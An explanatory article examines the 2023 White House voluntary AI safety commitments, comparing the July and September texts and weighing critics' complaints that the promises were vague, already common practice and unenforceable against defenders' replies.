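# Criticism and Defence of the 2023 White House Voluntary AI Commitments

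## What the companies promised in July and September 2023

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises about the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence. Seven companies accepted them on 21 July 2023, after talks with President Joe Biden's administration, and eight more accepted a revised version on 12 September. The promises concern generative AI, meaning systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that produce text, images or sound on request. They are what lawyers call soft law, norms that guide conduct but carry no legal penalty of their own. Congress had passed no general AI statute, and the administration offered the commitments as a step companies could take while it drafted an executive order and sought legislation. Academics, advocacy groups, journalists, lawyers and members of Congress soon disagreed about the commitments' value. Much of the disagreement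 is about wording, because the White House published two versions of the text, each with a press summary, or "fact sheet", in broader language.

### The signatories

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had met Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris that May. The administration said it had also consulted twenty other governments about the commitments. At the announcement, Biden called the promises "real" and "concrete" and said the companies would implement them immediately, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He added that managing the risk of AI would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight".

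Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House chief of staff Jeff Zients hosted the September round. The signatories were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, a more mixed group than in July. Cohere sells language models to businesses and Stability AI makes image generators, but Nvidia mainly designs chips, Scale AI prepares training data, and Palantir and Salesforce sell software to governments and companies. That mix probably explains some of the changes to the text, though the White House gave no reason for them in its announcement.

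Apple was the last company to sign, bringing the total to sixteen. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported Apple's signature on 26 July 2024, after the company had launched Apple Intelligence. The announcement does not indicate which of the two texts Apple accepted. Because the texts cover different models, it is unclear which models Apple's promises apply to. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories on public evidence.

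### The eight commitments

The July document, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, has a preamble and eight promises, grouped under safety (the first two), security (the next two) and trust (the last four). In plain words, the companies promised the following.

1. **Red-teaming.** They would test models by deliberately trying to make them fail or cause harm, using both their own staff and outside experts. The areas for attention were biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the effects of connecting a model to tools or physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias and discrimination. They would also advance safety research, including research on how AI systems reach their decisions, and publish their testing procedures.
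2. **Information sharing.** They would set up or join a forum to develop common standards for the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The drafters gave as an example of such standards the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The forum "can" help members exchange information about new capabilities and threats. The firm promise is therefore to take part in a forum, and no company undertook to hand over any particular piece of information.
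3. **Security of model weights.** Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. The companies would treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, restrict access to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a secure environment.
4. **Reports of weaknesses from outsiders.** They would offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who responsibly disclose unsafe behaviour and other flaws, or else add AI systems to the bug bounty programmes they already ran.
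5. **Watermarking and provenance.** A watermark is a signal inside an image, video or sound that a detector can find later; provenance data is a record of where the file came from. The companies would develop one or both for audio and visual content, and would build tools with which people could check whether a given item came from their system. The mark should identify the service or model and need not identify the user. Content that people can readily tell from reality is exempt, and so are the default voices of AI assistants.
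6. **Public reports.** With each significant new model they would publish an account of its safety evaluations, its limitations, its suitable and unsuitable uses, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities where publication would be irresponsible.
7. **Research on societal risks.** They would give priority to research on bias, discrimination and privacy. They also committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), to advancing AI safety research and to protecting children.
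8. **Public benefit.** They would support AI systems that help with problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. They would also support the education and training of students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

Some of the promises are much easier for an outsider to check than others. An outsider can check whether a company runs a bug bounty for its AI products, but "advancing privacy" has no obvious test, as critics immediately pointed out.

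### The scope clause

In the July text, a sentence before the first commitment limits the commitments that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". As an example, it gives models stronger than any then on the market, and it lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 among those already available.

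Read literally, the clause limited the promises about particular models to the next generation, and so excluded every model the public could use on the day the seven companies signed. OpenAI therefore did not promise in this document to red-team GPT-4 further, publish a report on it or even guard its weights, although those weights were unreleased and plainly valuable. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an early analysis on the research blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Ee and O'Brien thought the focus on future models was notable because the White House had seldom been so explicit about wanting frontier models managed.

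The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead applies its promises about particular models to generative models that are more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The next Cohere language model would be in scope if it beat Cohere's previous best, even if it remained well behind GPT-4, and a new Stability AI image generator would have to beat Stability's own best model, not DALL-E 2. This makes the September clause much more demanding than July's for companies behind the frontier, most of which could have released models for years under the July text without bringing one into scope.

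The following table sets out how the two clauses apply to a new model.

| The new model is | July text | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than every model on the market | In scope | In scope, unless its maker has a stronger one in-house |
| Stronger than its maker's earlier models, weaker than GPT-4 | Out of scope | In scope |
| Weaker than its maker's best, stronger than anything on the market in 2023 | In scope only if "current" means the date of signing | In scope only if "current" means the date of signing |
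| Weaker than its maker's best and weaker than GPT-4 | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The word "current" in the third row is ambiguous in both versions. If it refers to the date of signature, the benchmark stays at 2023 levels, and as the technology improves nearly every serious new model exceeds it. If it refers to the date of each new release, the benchmark rises with the industry (July) or with the company (September). On the second reading, a July signatory in second place could keep releasing strong models that the commitments never cover, and under either text a smaller, cheaper version of a flagship model would not be covered. The list of named models in the July clause fits the first reading slightly better, but the drafters put "e.g." before it, and the question remains open.

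The July examples compare a new model with those already "released", while the September text compares it with the best model the company has "produced", which, read literally, includes any model kept for internal use. A company with a powerful unreleased system could therefore release a weaker one that its promises did not cover. Neither text includes a way to measure "overall more powerful", so in practice each company would decide for itself whether a model qualified.

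Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model as of 31 December 2024, reasoning that the September clause refers to a company's most advanced model and the July clause lists several flagships. They acknowledged that other models might also fall within scope. This is a sensible working rule, but it is looser than the July wording, which might exclude a flagship that trailed its competitors.

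The clause applies only to the five of the eight commitments that contain the words "in scope" or "within scope": red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reports. Information sharing, research on societal risks and work on public benefit have no such limit, so they applied from the first day, whatever models a company had. The clause also does not cover some parts of the five limited commitments, such as the pledge of safety research in the first and the pledge in the fifth to work with standards bodies on telling AI-made images and sound from human ones. However, the clause restricts the promises that would change how a company releases a given product, while the unlimited ones are mostly promises to research, support and take part.

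### What else changed in September

Apart from the scope clause, the drafters altered the opening paragraph and the first two commitments. They left the other six commitments exactly as they were in July. The additions and deletions are these:

- The preamble disappeared, and with it the statement that the commitments were a first step towards binding obligations.
- The subject of the promises became "generative AI (foundation) model technology", where the July text has simply "AI technology". A foundation model is a large model that serves as the base for many different products.
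- A new sentence in the opening paragraph recognises that "different AI actors have different responsibilities" according to their roles in developing AI, and that how a company ranks and manages risks depends on the capabilities of each system.
- In the red-teaming commitment, the companies need attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".
- The phrase "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations" now qualifies both red-teaming and information sharing.

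Several of these qualifiers seem reasonable. It would be odd to ask Stability AI whether an image generator could copy itself to another server, and a company that tests a customer's system may have a confidentiality agreement to respect. But they have drawbacks. Each company decides which risks are relevant to its models, because no outside body does. Contractual obligations also differ from privacy law, because a company helps write its own contracts and could in principle agree to terms that bar it from sharing what it finds.

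The practical effect of the contracts phrase is hard to gauge. In the red-teaming commitment, it appears in a sentence saying the companies "understand" that robust red-teaming is essential, but not in the later sentence that promises a testing regime. In the information-sharing commitment, it qualifies what the forum "can" do, which was already optional. The relevance qualifier matters more because it applies directly to the list of dangers that testers must consider. For the eight September companies, the revised text therefore covered more models and allowed more discretion over how to test each one.

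These differences got little notice. The White House fact sheet of 12 September presents the new signatures as a second round that builds on the July commitments, and does not mention that the text was revised. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) described the September promises as "mirroring" those of July. The headings and the full text of six commitments match, but the two versions differ on which models are covered.

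### The fact sheets and the texts

Most people learned of the commitments through the fact sheets. AGORA, a public collection of AI policy documents, reproduces the July one as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). That fact sheet does not include the scope clause or indicate that one exists. In its first bullet, the companies commit to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their ...". The September fact sheet repeats the sentence word for word.

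The July text promises considerably less than the fact sheet. The companies commit to developing a red-teaming regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope". This wording excludes minor updates, models supplied privately to a few customers, and models below the benchmark. The commitment also omits the words "before their release". The drafters surely had testing before release in mind, since the preamble includes a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public, and the promised reports are to cover tests of a model's "fitness for deployment". But the fact sheet's sentence does not appear among the promises, so a reader could not hold a company to its exact wording.

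Other bullets in the fact sheet go further than the text in similar ways:

- On watermarking, the fact sheet has users knowing "when content is AI generated". The commitment covers audio and visual content only, and only from systems within scope that a company introduces after it has developed its watermark. Ee and O'Brien noticed the absence of text straight away and pointed out that AI-written disinformation would remain a concern.
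- On bias and discrimination, the fact sheet includes a commitment to "rolling out AI that mitigates" these dangers. The text has a commitment to give priority to research on them, along with a general pledge to manage risks proactively.
- On weights, the companies agree in the fact sheet that release should happen only when they intend it and have considered the security risks. The text is about preventing theft and leaks, and contains nothing on how a company should decide to publish its weights deliberately, as Meta had done with some of its models.
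- On public reporting, the fact sheet refers to the companies' "AI systems" in general, where the text is confined to significant new model releases within scope.

Biden's speech also went a little beyond the text. He described the companies as making the results of their risk assessments public, and left out the exception for findings too dangerous to publish. Early news coverage followed the summary. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023), an Associated Press report of 21 July, quoted the White House statement on security testing by independent experts but did not mention that the commitment was limited to future frontier models. Some of the praise and criticism in the following weeks was therefore about promises the companies had not made in quite that form.

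The full text was still easy to find. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, a post on its website, reproduces the July list with the scope clause but without the preamble.

Both texts also allow individual companies to make additional commitments. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) endorsed all eight promises and announced several of the company's own. The separate list of these, which Microsoft (2023) dated 19 July, begins with a promise to continue testing its AI systems before release and on an ongoing basis, with no frontier threshold limiting which systems are covered. For high-risk systems, Microsoft promised red-teaming before deployment by qualified experts independent of the product team. On testing, Microsoft's list is closer than the common text to the sentence in the fact sheet.

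### How long the promises last, and what they lack

Neither text contains a deadline for building a watermark, opening a bounty programme or meeting any other commitment. The July preamble and both fact sheets say only that the companies are making or undertaking the commitments immediately. The watermarking promise covers only systems that a company introduces after developing the watermark, so each company controls when the promise takes effect.

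Neither text appoints anyone to monitor the companies. O'Brien and Miller observed on the day of the July announcement that the commitments called for some third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The reports promised in the sixth commitment are about models, and no company promised to report its progress on the eight commitments. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor implementation or inform the public about it. The texts also set no penalty for breaking a promise and no procedure for withdrawing one.

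In an identical sentence in both texts, the companies say they "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The sentence gives no end date, and it does not specify who would judge whether a new rule covers "substantially the same issues" or whether a state or foreign law would count. The commitments did not depend on any particular presidential act, and Wang and colleagues note that the January 2025 rescission of Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI did not undo them.

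The White House presented the commitments as a step towards law rather than a substitute for it. The July preamble called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that managing the risks of AI would require new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement. The September text dropped the preamble, but the accompanying fact sheet made a similar point in softer words, calling the commitments "an important bridge to government action". The opening paragraph of both texts also describes the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime".

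## The criticism that the promises were vague and already common practice

Many people who read the commitments in the first weeks expected them to change very little. Some promises described things the companies already did, so a company could keep them without altering its behaviour. Others were worded so loosely that no outsider could show a breach, so a company could neglect them without consequence. By this argument, a promise with no legal penalty works mainly through embarrassment, so it changes a company's behaviour only if it asks for something the company would not have done anyway and outsiders can show when the company has failed to do it.

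The argument is a little too quick to dismiss promises to continue existing practice. Companies drop good practices when money is short or a rival is about to release something, so such promises can have value. This was a concern in 2023, when Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, cited recent cuts to trust and safety teams as a reason for scepticism (Tech Brew, *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*). But a promise to continue helps only if somebody notices when the company stops, so vagueness is the more serious of the two complaints.

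### Roose, the lawyers and the Northeastern researchers

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, made both criticisms in *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?* (2023). He noted that the companies already red-teamed their models before release, and that the White House had given little detail about what the tests would involve or who would run them. He still thought a public promise to continue was useful, and he wanted the industry to agree on a standard set of tests. He also found the information-sharing promise vague. Several companies already published papers and safety documents but had withheld some facts, as OpenAI did with the size of GPT-4.

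Roose thought better protection for model weights was an obvious thing to ask for, since the weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked earlier that year. He could not tell what the promise about outside reports of flaws meant, and wondered whether a feedback button in an app would satisfy it. He welcomed the watermarking pledge but doubted that anyone could fully solve the problem of detecting AI output. He asked how often companies would have to write public reports and in how much detail. He found the promise to prioritise research on societal risks about as vague as a promise can be, and thought few people would object to the one about society's greatest challenges. Overall he judged the commitments more symbolic than substantive, though a reasonable first step.

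Roose worked from the fact sheet, and the full July text answers some of his questions. The fact sheet refers to a "robust reporting mechanism" for flaws, while the full text lists bounties, contests and prizes, so a feedback button would not be enough. The full text also gives five areas for testers to cover, brings in "independent domain experts", and calls for one report with each significant new release within scope. Neither document specifies how detailed the reports or how thorough the tests must be, so his criticism holds on those points.

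The law firm Slaughter and May raised similar doubts in a blog post for business readers. The post attributes the doubts to "commentators", and they closely resemble Roose's, so it is better evidence that the criticism had spread than that someone else had reached it independently. The firm's lawyers welcomed the companies' public commitment to testing, but added that the companies would test their models anyway and that the commitment did not specify what the testing would involve or who would do it.

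The lawyers also asked whether the commitments would make companies disclose more than they wanted to. Some companies already released certain information about their models and withheld the rest, citing competition and safety. The commitments let companies withhold findings that would be irresponsible to publish on safety grounds, but they have no matching exception for commercial secrets. On paper, a company therefore could not cite competition as a reason to leave out, for instance, its adversarial testing results. However, the list of required contents does not include a model's size or training data, the facts OpenAI had withheld about GPT-4, so the commitments would not make companies disclose them.

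Researchers at Northeastern University in Boston gave a wider range of reactions in the university's *Leading Tech Companies Sign White House Pledge to Develop Responsible AI Testing* (2023). Yakov Bart thought the agreement appeared "to merely endorse the existing initiatives" of the companies. Tomo Lazovich worried that the participating companies would decide what "safe" means for their models. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, the director of research, objected that nobody knew how to do the external testing, because the risks went well beyond cybersecurity to ethics, intellectual property and competence.

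Bart and Baeza-Yates cannot both be entirely right about testing, because if nobody knew how to do it, the companies were not already doing it, at least not well. There is some evidence for each view. OpenAI had used external red-teamers since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The education company DeepLearning.AI likewise reported in a news item, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, that many established companies employed independent parties to test for safety and security, and judged every commitment except watermarking relatively easy to fulfil.

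In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on an earlier language model called Gopher and Anthropic's on two versions of Claude. Some organisers ran a single round, and others used early results to decide where to look next. Testers included hand-picked specialists, crowdworkers and other language models. Crowdworkers with little time tended to return to whatever harm was easiest to provoke, so harder risks might go untested. For half of the exercises, organisers published no specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. The study covered only exercises that companies chose to disclose, and private testing may have been different.

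The term "red-teaming" was therefore already in common use, but the work it described was much less common. A promise to test thoroughly and publish the results would have required several signatories to do something new. However, the red-teaming commitment is worded so loosely that nearly all of these exercises satisfy it, so a company could keep it without changing what it did. The criticism that the promises were already common practice thus depends on the criticism that they were vague.

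### Was watermarking the exception?

Critics who agreed about the other commitments disagreed about watermarking. A week after the announcement, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, told his readers that most of the points were so vague that the White House and the companies could "declare success without doing much that they don't already do" (Ng, 2023, *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!*). But he considered watermarking concrete, measurable and costly to the companies, which might lose customers over it. He proposed looking back after three or six months to see which companies had built a robust watermark, a weak one that customers could pay to avoid, or none.

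Christo Wilson, one of the Northeastern researchers, was puzzled by the idea of watermarking. He said it had "never worked before" as a deterrent to copyright infringement, and he did not see how it would work under more challenging conditions. He welcomed the promise of external testing but wanted to see whether the companies followed through.

Ng and Wilson were mostly answering different questions. Ng asked whether outsiders could tell if a company had shipped a watermark, and Wilson asked whether the watermark would do any good. If a company shipped one on time but any determined forger could remove it, both would be right. The word "robust" in the commitment should rule out that result, but the text includes no test of robustness.

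Ng's test is also stricter than the commitment. He allows three or six months, but the commitment sets no deadline, so a company with no watermark after half a year had not broken it. His main example of a customer who would dislike watermarks was a business that uses a language model to write marketing copy, but the commitment does not cover text. His point holds for images and sound, where the companies promised something most of them did not yet do, and the result would be public.

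### The eight commitments sorted by wording

The headings of the commitments often use different verbs from the sentences beneath them. "Invest in cybersecurity" sounds open-ended, but under it the companies promise to restrict who can access the model weights. It is better to sort the promises by the sentences in which the companies "commit", "agree" or state what they "will" do. Some of these sentences describe a specific act that a person with full access to the company could confirm had happened. Some describe an effort, in which the company works at something without promising a result. One describes an aspiration, a good outcome with almost no detail about what the company will do to bring it about.

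Bug bounties are the clearest specific action in the commitments. The companies commit to "establishing" bounties, contests or prizes for systems within scope, or to adding AI systems to programmes they already run. A bounty has to be public to attract anyone, so its absence is easy to prove, but its adequacy is harder to judge. In Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the laboratories' safety work, said that even a bounty which left out many problems with models "arguably complies".

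Outsiders can also check the commitment to publish reports, because anyone can see that a report is missing. The contents are less firm, since the reports "should" include the listed items, and the duty applies only to "significant" releases, a word the drafters did not define. The watermarking commitment is also specific, because the companies agree to develop a working mechanism and a tool for checking content, but it has no deadline, so an outsider can never say it is overdue.

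The weight security commitment lists specific measures, although its heading describes only an effort. It also sets a benchmark for the insider programme, which must be consistent with the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. But outsiders cannot observe these measures because they take place inside the company. Tim Fist, a fellow at the think tank Center for a New American Security, asked for ways in which companies could prove that they had met particular commitments. He told CNAS (2023) that, especially in security, there is a big difference between doing something on paper and doing enough of it to reduce the risk.

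Red-teaming is the hardest commitment to classify. The companies commit to a testing regime, with independent experts, for all major public releases within scope, which is a specific act because a regime either exists or does not. But they promise only to give "significant attention" to the five listed dangers, which is a promise of effort. Red-teaming fits best among the specific acts, though the commitment sets no minimum amount of testing.

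On information sharing and research on societal risks, the companies promise only effort. They commit to "work toward" information sharing, and the one specific act they promise is to establish or join a forum. They also commit to "prioritize" research on societal risks, but the text does not name what the research should come ahead of, so an outsider would need the companies' budgets and staffing to judge whether they had done so. They then commit only "generally" to privacy, child protection and other goals. Wang and colleagues, who turned the commitments into a scoring scheme, found this the clearest case of vagueness on the list, because protecting children could mean blocking abusive images or supervising young users.

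The remaining promise, about society's greatest challenges, is an aspiration. The companies agree to "support" research on systems that can help with climate change or cancer, but they specify no amount, partner or date. The heading commits them to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems", which was already their business, so a company could largely keep this promise by selling its product to a hospital.

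The table applies the two complaints to each commitment.

| Commitment | Kind of promise | Existing practice in July 2023? | What an outsider could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Specific act of no fixed size | Yes at several companies, in very different forms | That no outside testing took place, if the company publishes its procedures |
| Information sharing | Effort | Partly; four signatories founded a new forum that month | That a company belongs to no forum |
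| Weight security | Specific act | Probably, as theft would hurt the company | Very little, short of a leak |
| Bug bounties | Specific act | At OpenAI, which had begun one that year | That no programme exists |
| Watermarking | Specific act with no date | Mostly not | Little until the company announces a tool |
| Public reports | Specific act | Partly | That a report is missing |
| Research on societal risks | Effort | Yes | Almost nothing |
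| Society's greatest challenges | Aspiration | Yes | Almost nothing |

Only bug bounties and public reports hold up reasonably well against both criticisms, with watermarking close behind. The scope clause limits all five specific acts but none of the looser promises.

### Three imagined releases

The red-teaming commitment got the most attention of the eight and is a fair test of how much the wording rules out. Three hypothetical models, each released to the public by one of the July signatories, can illustrate this.

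A company that tested a model stronger than GPT-4 thoroughly, but only with its own staff, would break the promise. The heading commits it to "internal and external red-teaming", and the regime must include "drawing on independent domain experts". The company might reply that outside specialists had advised on the design of the tests, which would satisfy the second phrase on a generous reading, but not the heading. The breach would probably come to light, because the company has also promised to disclose its red-teaming procedures in its public report, and readers would ask why if the report did not mention outside testers.

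If the company gives the same model to a group of outside biologists and security specialists for two days before launch, it very likely keeps the promise, because the text sets no minimum for the length of the test, the number of testers or their access. A critic could argue that two days across five areas of danger cannot amount to "significant attention". The company would answer that its own staff had spent months on the same areas and that the phrase applies to the testing regime as a whole, and nothing in the text would contradict this. However, the evidence of Feffer and colleagues suggests that people tend to stick to the easy failures in a test this short.

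The company would also have kept its red-teaming commitment whatever the two days of testing found, even if testers learned that the model gives useful help with a nerve agent and the company launched it the next day. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the commitments do not explain how red-team results should affect the decision to release, or whether outsiders will see the final version or an earlier one that training may still change. The duty to release only safe products appears in the July preamble, not among the eight promises. Short testing was also realistic. In 2024 Transformer relayed a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, a later flagship model, through in one week.

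Finally, the company releases a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it. This breaks no commitment, because the commitments do not cover models weaker than GPT-4. The model could still help a novice with most of what GPT-4 could. If it was better than GPT-4 at programming but worse at chemistry, outsiders would also find it hard to dispute the company's judgement about whether the commitments covered it.

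So the wording forbids only one of the three releases, the one the leading companies were least likely to attempt because they already used outside testers. It permits the two that would tempt a company in a hurry. A signatory that had never used outside testers would have had to start, which is a modest effect.

### The reply: detail and a common baseline

Other readers saw more substance in the documents. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023) of the think tank New America gave the companies some credit for "reasonably detailed statements of intent", but found them vague on accountability, enforcement and timelines. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), from the law firm DWT, said the commitments would provide "some measure of accountability" while binding rules were being developed.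 Nonnecke, so sceptical in Tech Brew, was much more positive a few days later in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023). She granted that it was easy to call the commitments too weak and too vague, but thought testing and reporting would produce extensive documentation of what the companies did and found, which would be useful evidence for a regulator.

The point about detail is right for part of the list. Because the commitments named self-replication as something testers must consider, Stein-Perlman could tell Transformer in 2024 that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta's spokesperson replied that the company did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could count as a precursor. Naming a specific risk helped reveal a possible gap, but Meta could still cite a related test instead. The public reports must also include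 the results of adversarial testing, which goes beyond what half of the six organisers counted by Feffer and colleagues had shared. The detail on weight security helps least, because outsiders cannot compare it with what the company does.

Nonnecke's argument is weaker on vagueness than it looks, because a loosely specified test produces a vague record. She conceded that the companies had financial incentives to write evaluations and reports that made their systems look good.

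The drafters also had some excuse for not specifying the tests. The red-teaming commitment itself calls the evaluation of models "an open area of scientific inquiry". Months later, Feffer and colleagues found no agreed method, and they called the definition of red-teaming in Biden's executive order of October 2023 "strikingly vague". Nobody in July 2023 could have set a sound passing score for biological risk. But the companies could have promised to publish how many outsiders tested a model, for how long, with what access and on which version. Questions about such details make up much of the checklist that Feffer and colleagues proposed for future exercises, and companies can answer them without settled science. The promise to disclose "procedures" might cover these details, if a company chose to read it that way.

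The other half of the reply is that the commitments gave rival companies their first common public baseline. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Inflection, said in an interview after the White House meeting that the field was "supercompetitive" and that the companies "wouldn't come together under other circumstances" (Claims Journal, 2023). The economic argument for this is sound, because a company that tests carefully or marks its images as artificial bears a cost that its rivals avoid, and so has a reason to hold back unless they do the same. Ng made this case for watermarking, where a joint promise "reduces the competitive pressure to avoid" it. Ee and O'Brien added that researchers had worried that antitrust law might limit cooperation on safety, and that the White House's endorsement of information sharing might ease that worry.

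This part of the reply answers the complaint about existing practice fairly well. OpenAI already used outside testers, but that did not mean all seven companies would go on doing so, and a public list let outsiders compare them under the same headings. The reply answers the complaint about vagueness poorly. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suggested to Tech Brew that the vagueness might reflect what the companies were willing to agree to. That seems plausible for a text that had to suit both Meta, which published the weights of some of its models, and companies that kept theirs private. A company will test its models carefully more readily if it believes that its rivals do too. But under this wording one signatory could spend six months with outside experts and another two days, and both could truthfully report that they had kept the promise.

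## The criticism that no one could make the companies keep them

Even the clearest of the eight promises depended on the companies' goodwill, because the White House appointed nobody to check on them and set no penalty for a breach. Critics concluded that a company would break its promises once keeping them became expensive.

The argument is about incentives. Suppose a signatory is behind schedule and could launch a model on time by cancelling the outside testing it had promised. It would gain the value of an earlier launch, and it would lose money only if outsiders found out and the bad publicity hurt its business. Using invented figures, say the earlier launch is worth $50 million, the publicity would cost $200 million, and the chance of discovery is one in ten. The expected loss is $20 million, so the company gains on average by breaking its promise. A monitor who raised the chance of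 discovery to one in two would raise the expected loss to $100 million, which would make keeping the promise the better financial choice without any new penalty. A large enough fine would have the same effect, even if the chance of discovery stayed at one in ten.

The lack of a monitor and the lack of a penalty are therefore separate faults, and fixing either would have helped. Real companies do not decide this neatly, and some have staff or business customers who would object to a broken promise. But the pressure to break a promise is strongest when a launch is worth most, which is probably also when careful testing matters most.

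### The advocacy groups and the Heritage Foundation

Most advocacy groups thanked Biden before they criticised the commitments. On the day of the announcement, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group in Washington, thanked the administration for its effort but said that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech" (EPIC (2023)). She wanted Congress and federal regulators to set enforceable rules on fairness, transparency, privacy and civil rights. A few days later, EPIC added in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies* that the announcement included no method for holding the companies accountable. In remarks collected by Common Dreams, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who led the Center for Democracy & Technology, similarly called red-teaming, information sharing and transparency essential,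 and asked for "enforceable accountability measures" to go with them.

Nicole Gill, the executive director of Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, was less inclined to wait for Congress. In the group's *Statement on Big Tech Companies' Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023), she argued that companies should have to prove their products safe before deployment. She also urged the administration to use the powers it already had, including statutes against voter suppression and foreign election interference, and the Federal Trade Commission's rule-making on commercial surveillance. She was asking officials to apply existing law to the harms of AI, not claiming that it could enforce the commitments.

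James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, said that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges and put profit ahead of accountability (Common Sense Media's *Statement on White House Commitment to Managing the Risks* (2023)). If he was right, more precise promises would not have helped much. His organisation had announced its own ratings of AI products that week, which would give families some outside scrutiny of what they used. But reviewers of finished products cannot see how a company guards its model weights or how long it spent on testing.

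Justin Kloczko of Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, asked who, if anyone, the companies had to answer to when they reported on risks. In Consumer Watchdog's *The White House AI Guidelines*, he proposed an executive order requiring companies to follow the government's existing guidance, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This was optimistic, because executive orders mainly direct federal agencies, and a president can use one to bind private companies only where a statute or the Constitution already gives him the power.

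Jake Denton, a research associate at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the pledge was "toothless", that there was no indication of enforcement and that everything would "continue on essentially as normal" (Daily Caller News Foundation's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech*). He expected the administration to treat the announcement as a victory lap. Asked about a June fundraiser for Biden hosted by Microsoft's chief technology officer, he said that Microsoft was calling the shots. The fundraiser is weak evidence for that, because it does not show that Microsoft shaped any of the eight promises.

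Two others in the same article disagreed with Denton from the right. Charles Sauer of the Market Institute thought the government was strong-arming the companies and wanted it to stay out of innovation. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the commitments a good place to start, and said they would "at best" buy time for industry and lawmakers to agree on which rules needed the force of law. Sauer's complaint is hard to reconcile with Denton's. Even if the White House pressed the companies to sign, it had no way to make them comply.

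The commitments also did not cover companies that had not signed. In a statement published by Nextgov (2023), Collin Walke, a lawyer and former Oklahoma state representative, said that self-policing was not sufficient and that many other companies would go on building AI tools without any oversight. Reaching those companies would have required a statute, because a monitor and a penalty for the seven signatories would not have applied to them.

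### The reaction in Congress

Members of Congress who commented in the first days mostly welcomed the commitments and also asked for legislation. Axios gathered several of their statements. Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, said it was essential that Congress take further action "before it's too late". Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said it was good that the administration had secured commitments from the major companies, but that "congressional action is needed". Angus King, an independent from Maine, praised the watermarking pledge in particular and said more needed to be done. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to Biden asking him to extend the commitments to more products, while acknowledging that responsibility ultimately lay with Congress.

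Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, went furthest in his criticism. He chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which held a hearing on AI regulation the following week. In his remarks, which his office published as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, he called the eight commitments "profoundly significant" and thanked the president, then told the witnesses that they all knew the commitments were "unspecific and unenforceable". He complained that on some of the most serious issues the companies had promised only to give attention to the problem, which accurately describes the wording of the red-teaming commitment.

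Blumenthal also said the promises on security testing and transparency showed that these goals were achievable and would not stifle innovation. A company that has publicly agreed to outside testing will find it harder to tell Congress that a law requiring it is unworkable. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former Biden adviser, made a similar point in remarks collected by Common Dreams. On this view, the commitments could help a law pass even if nobody enforced them.

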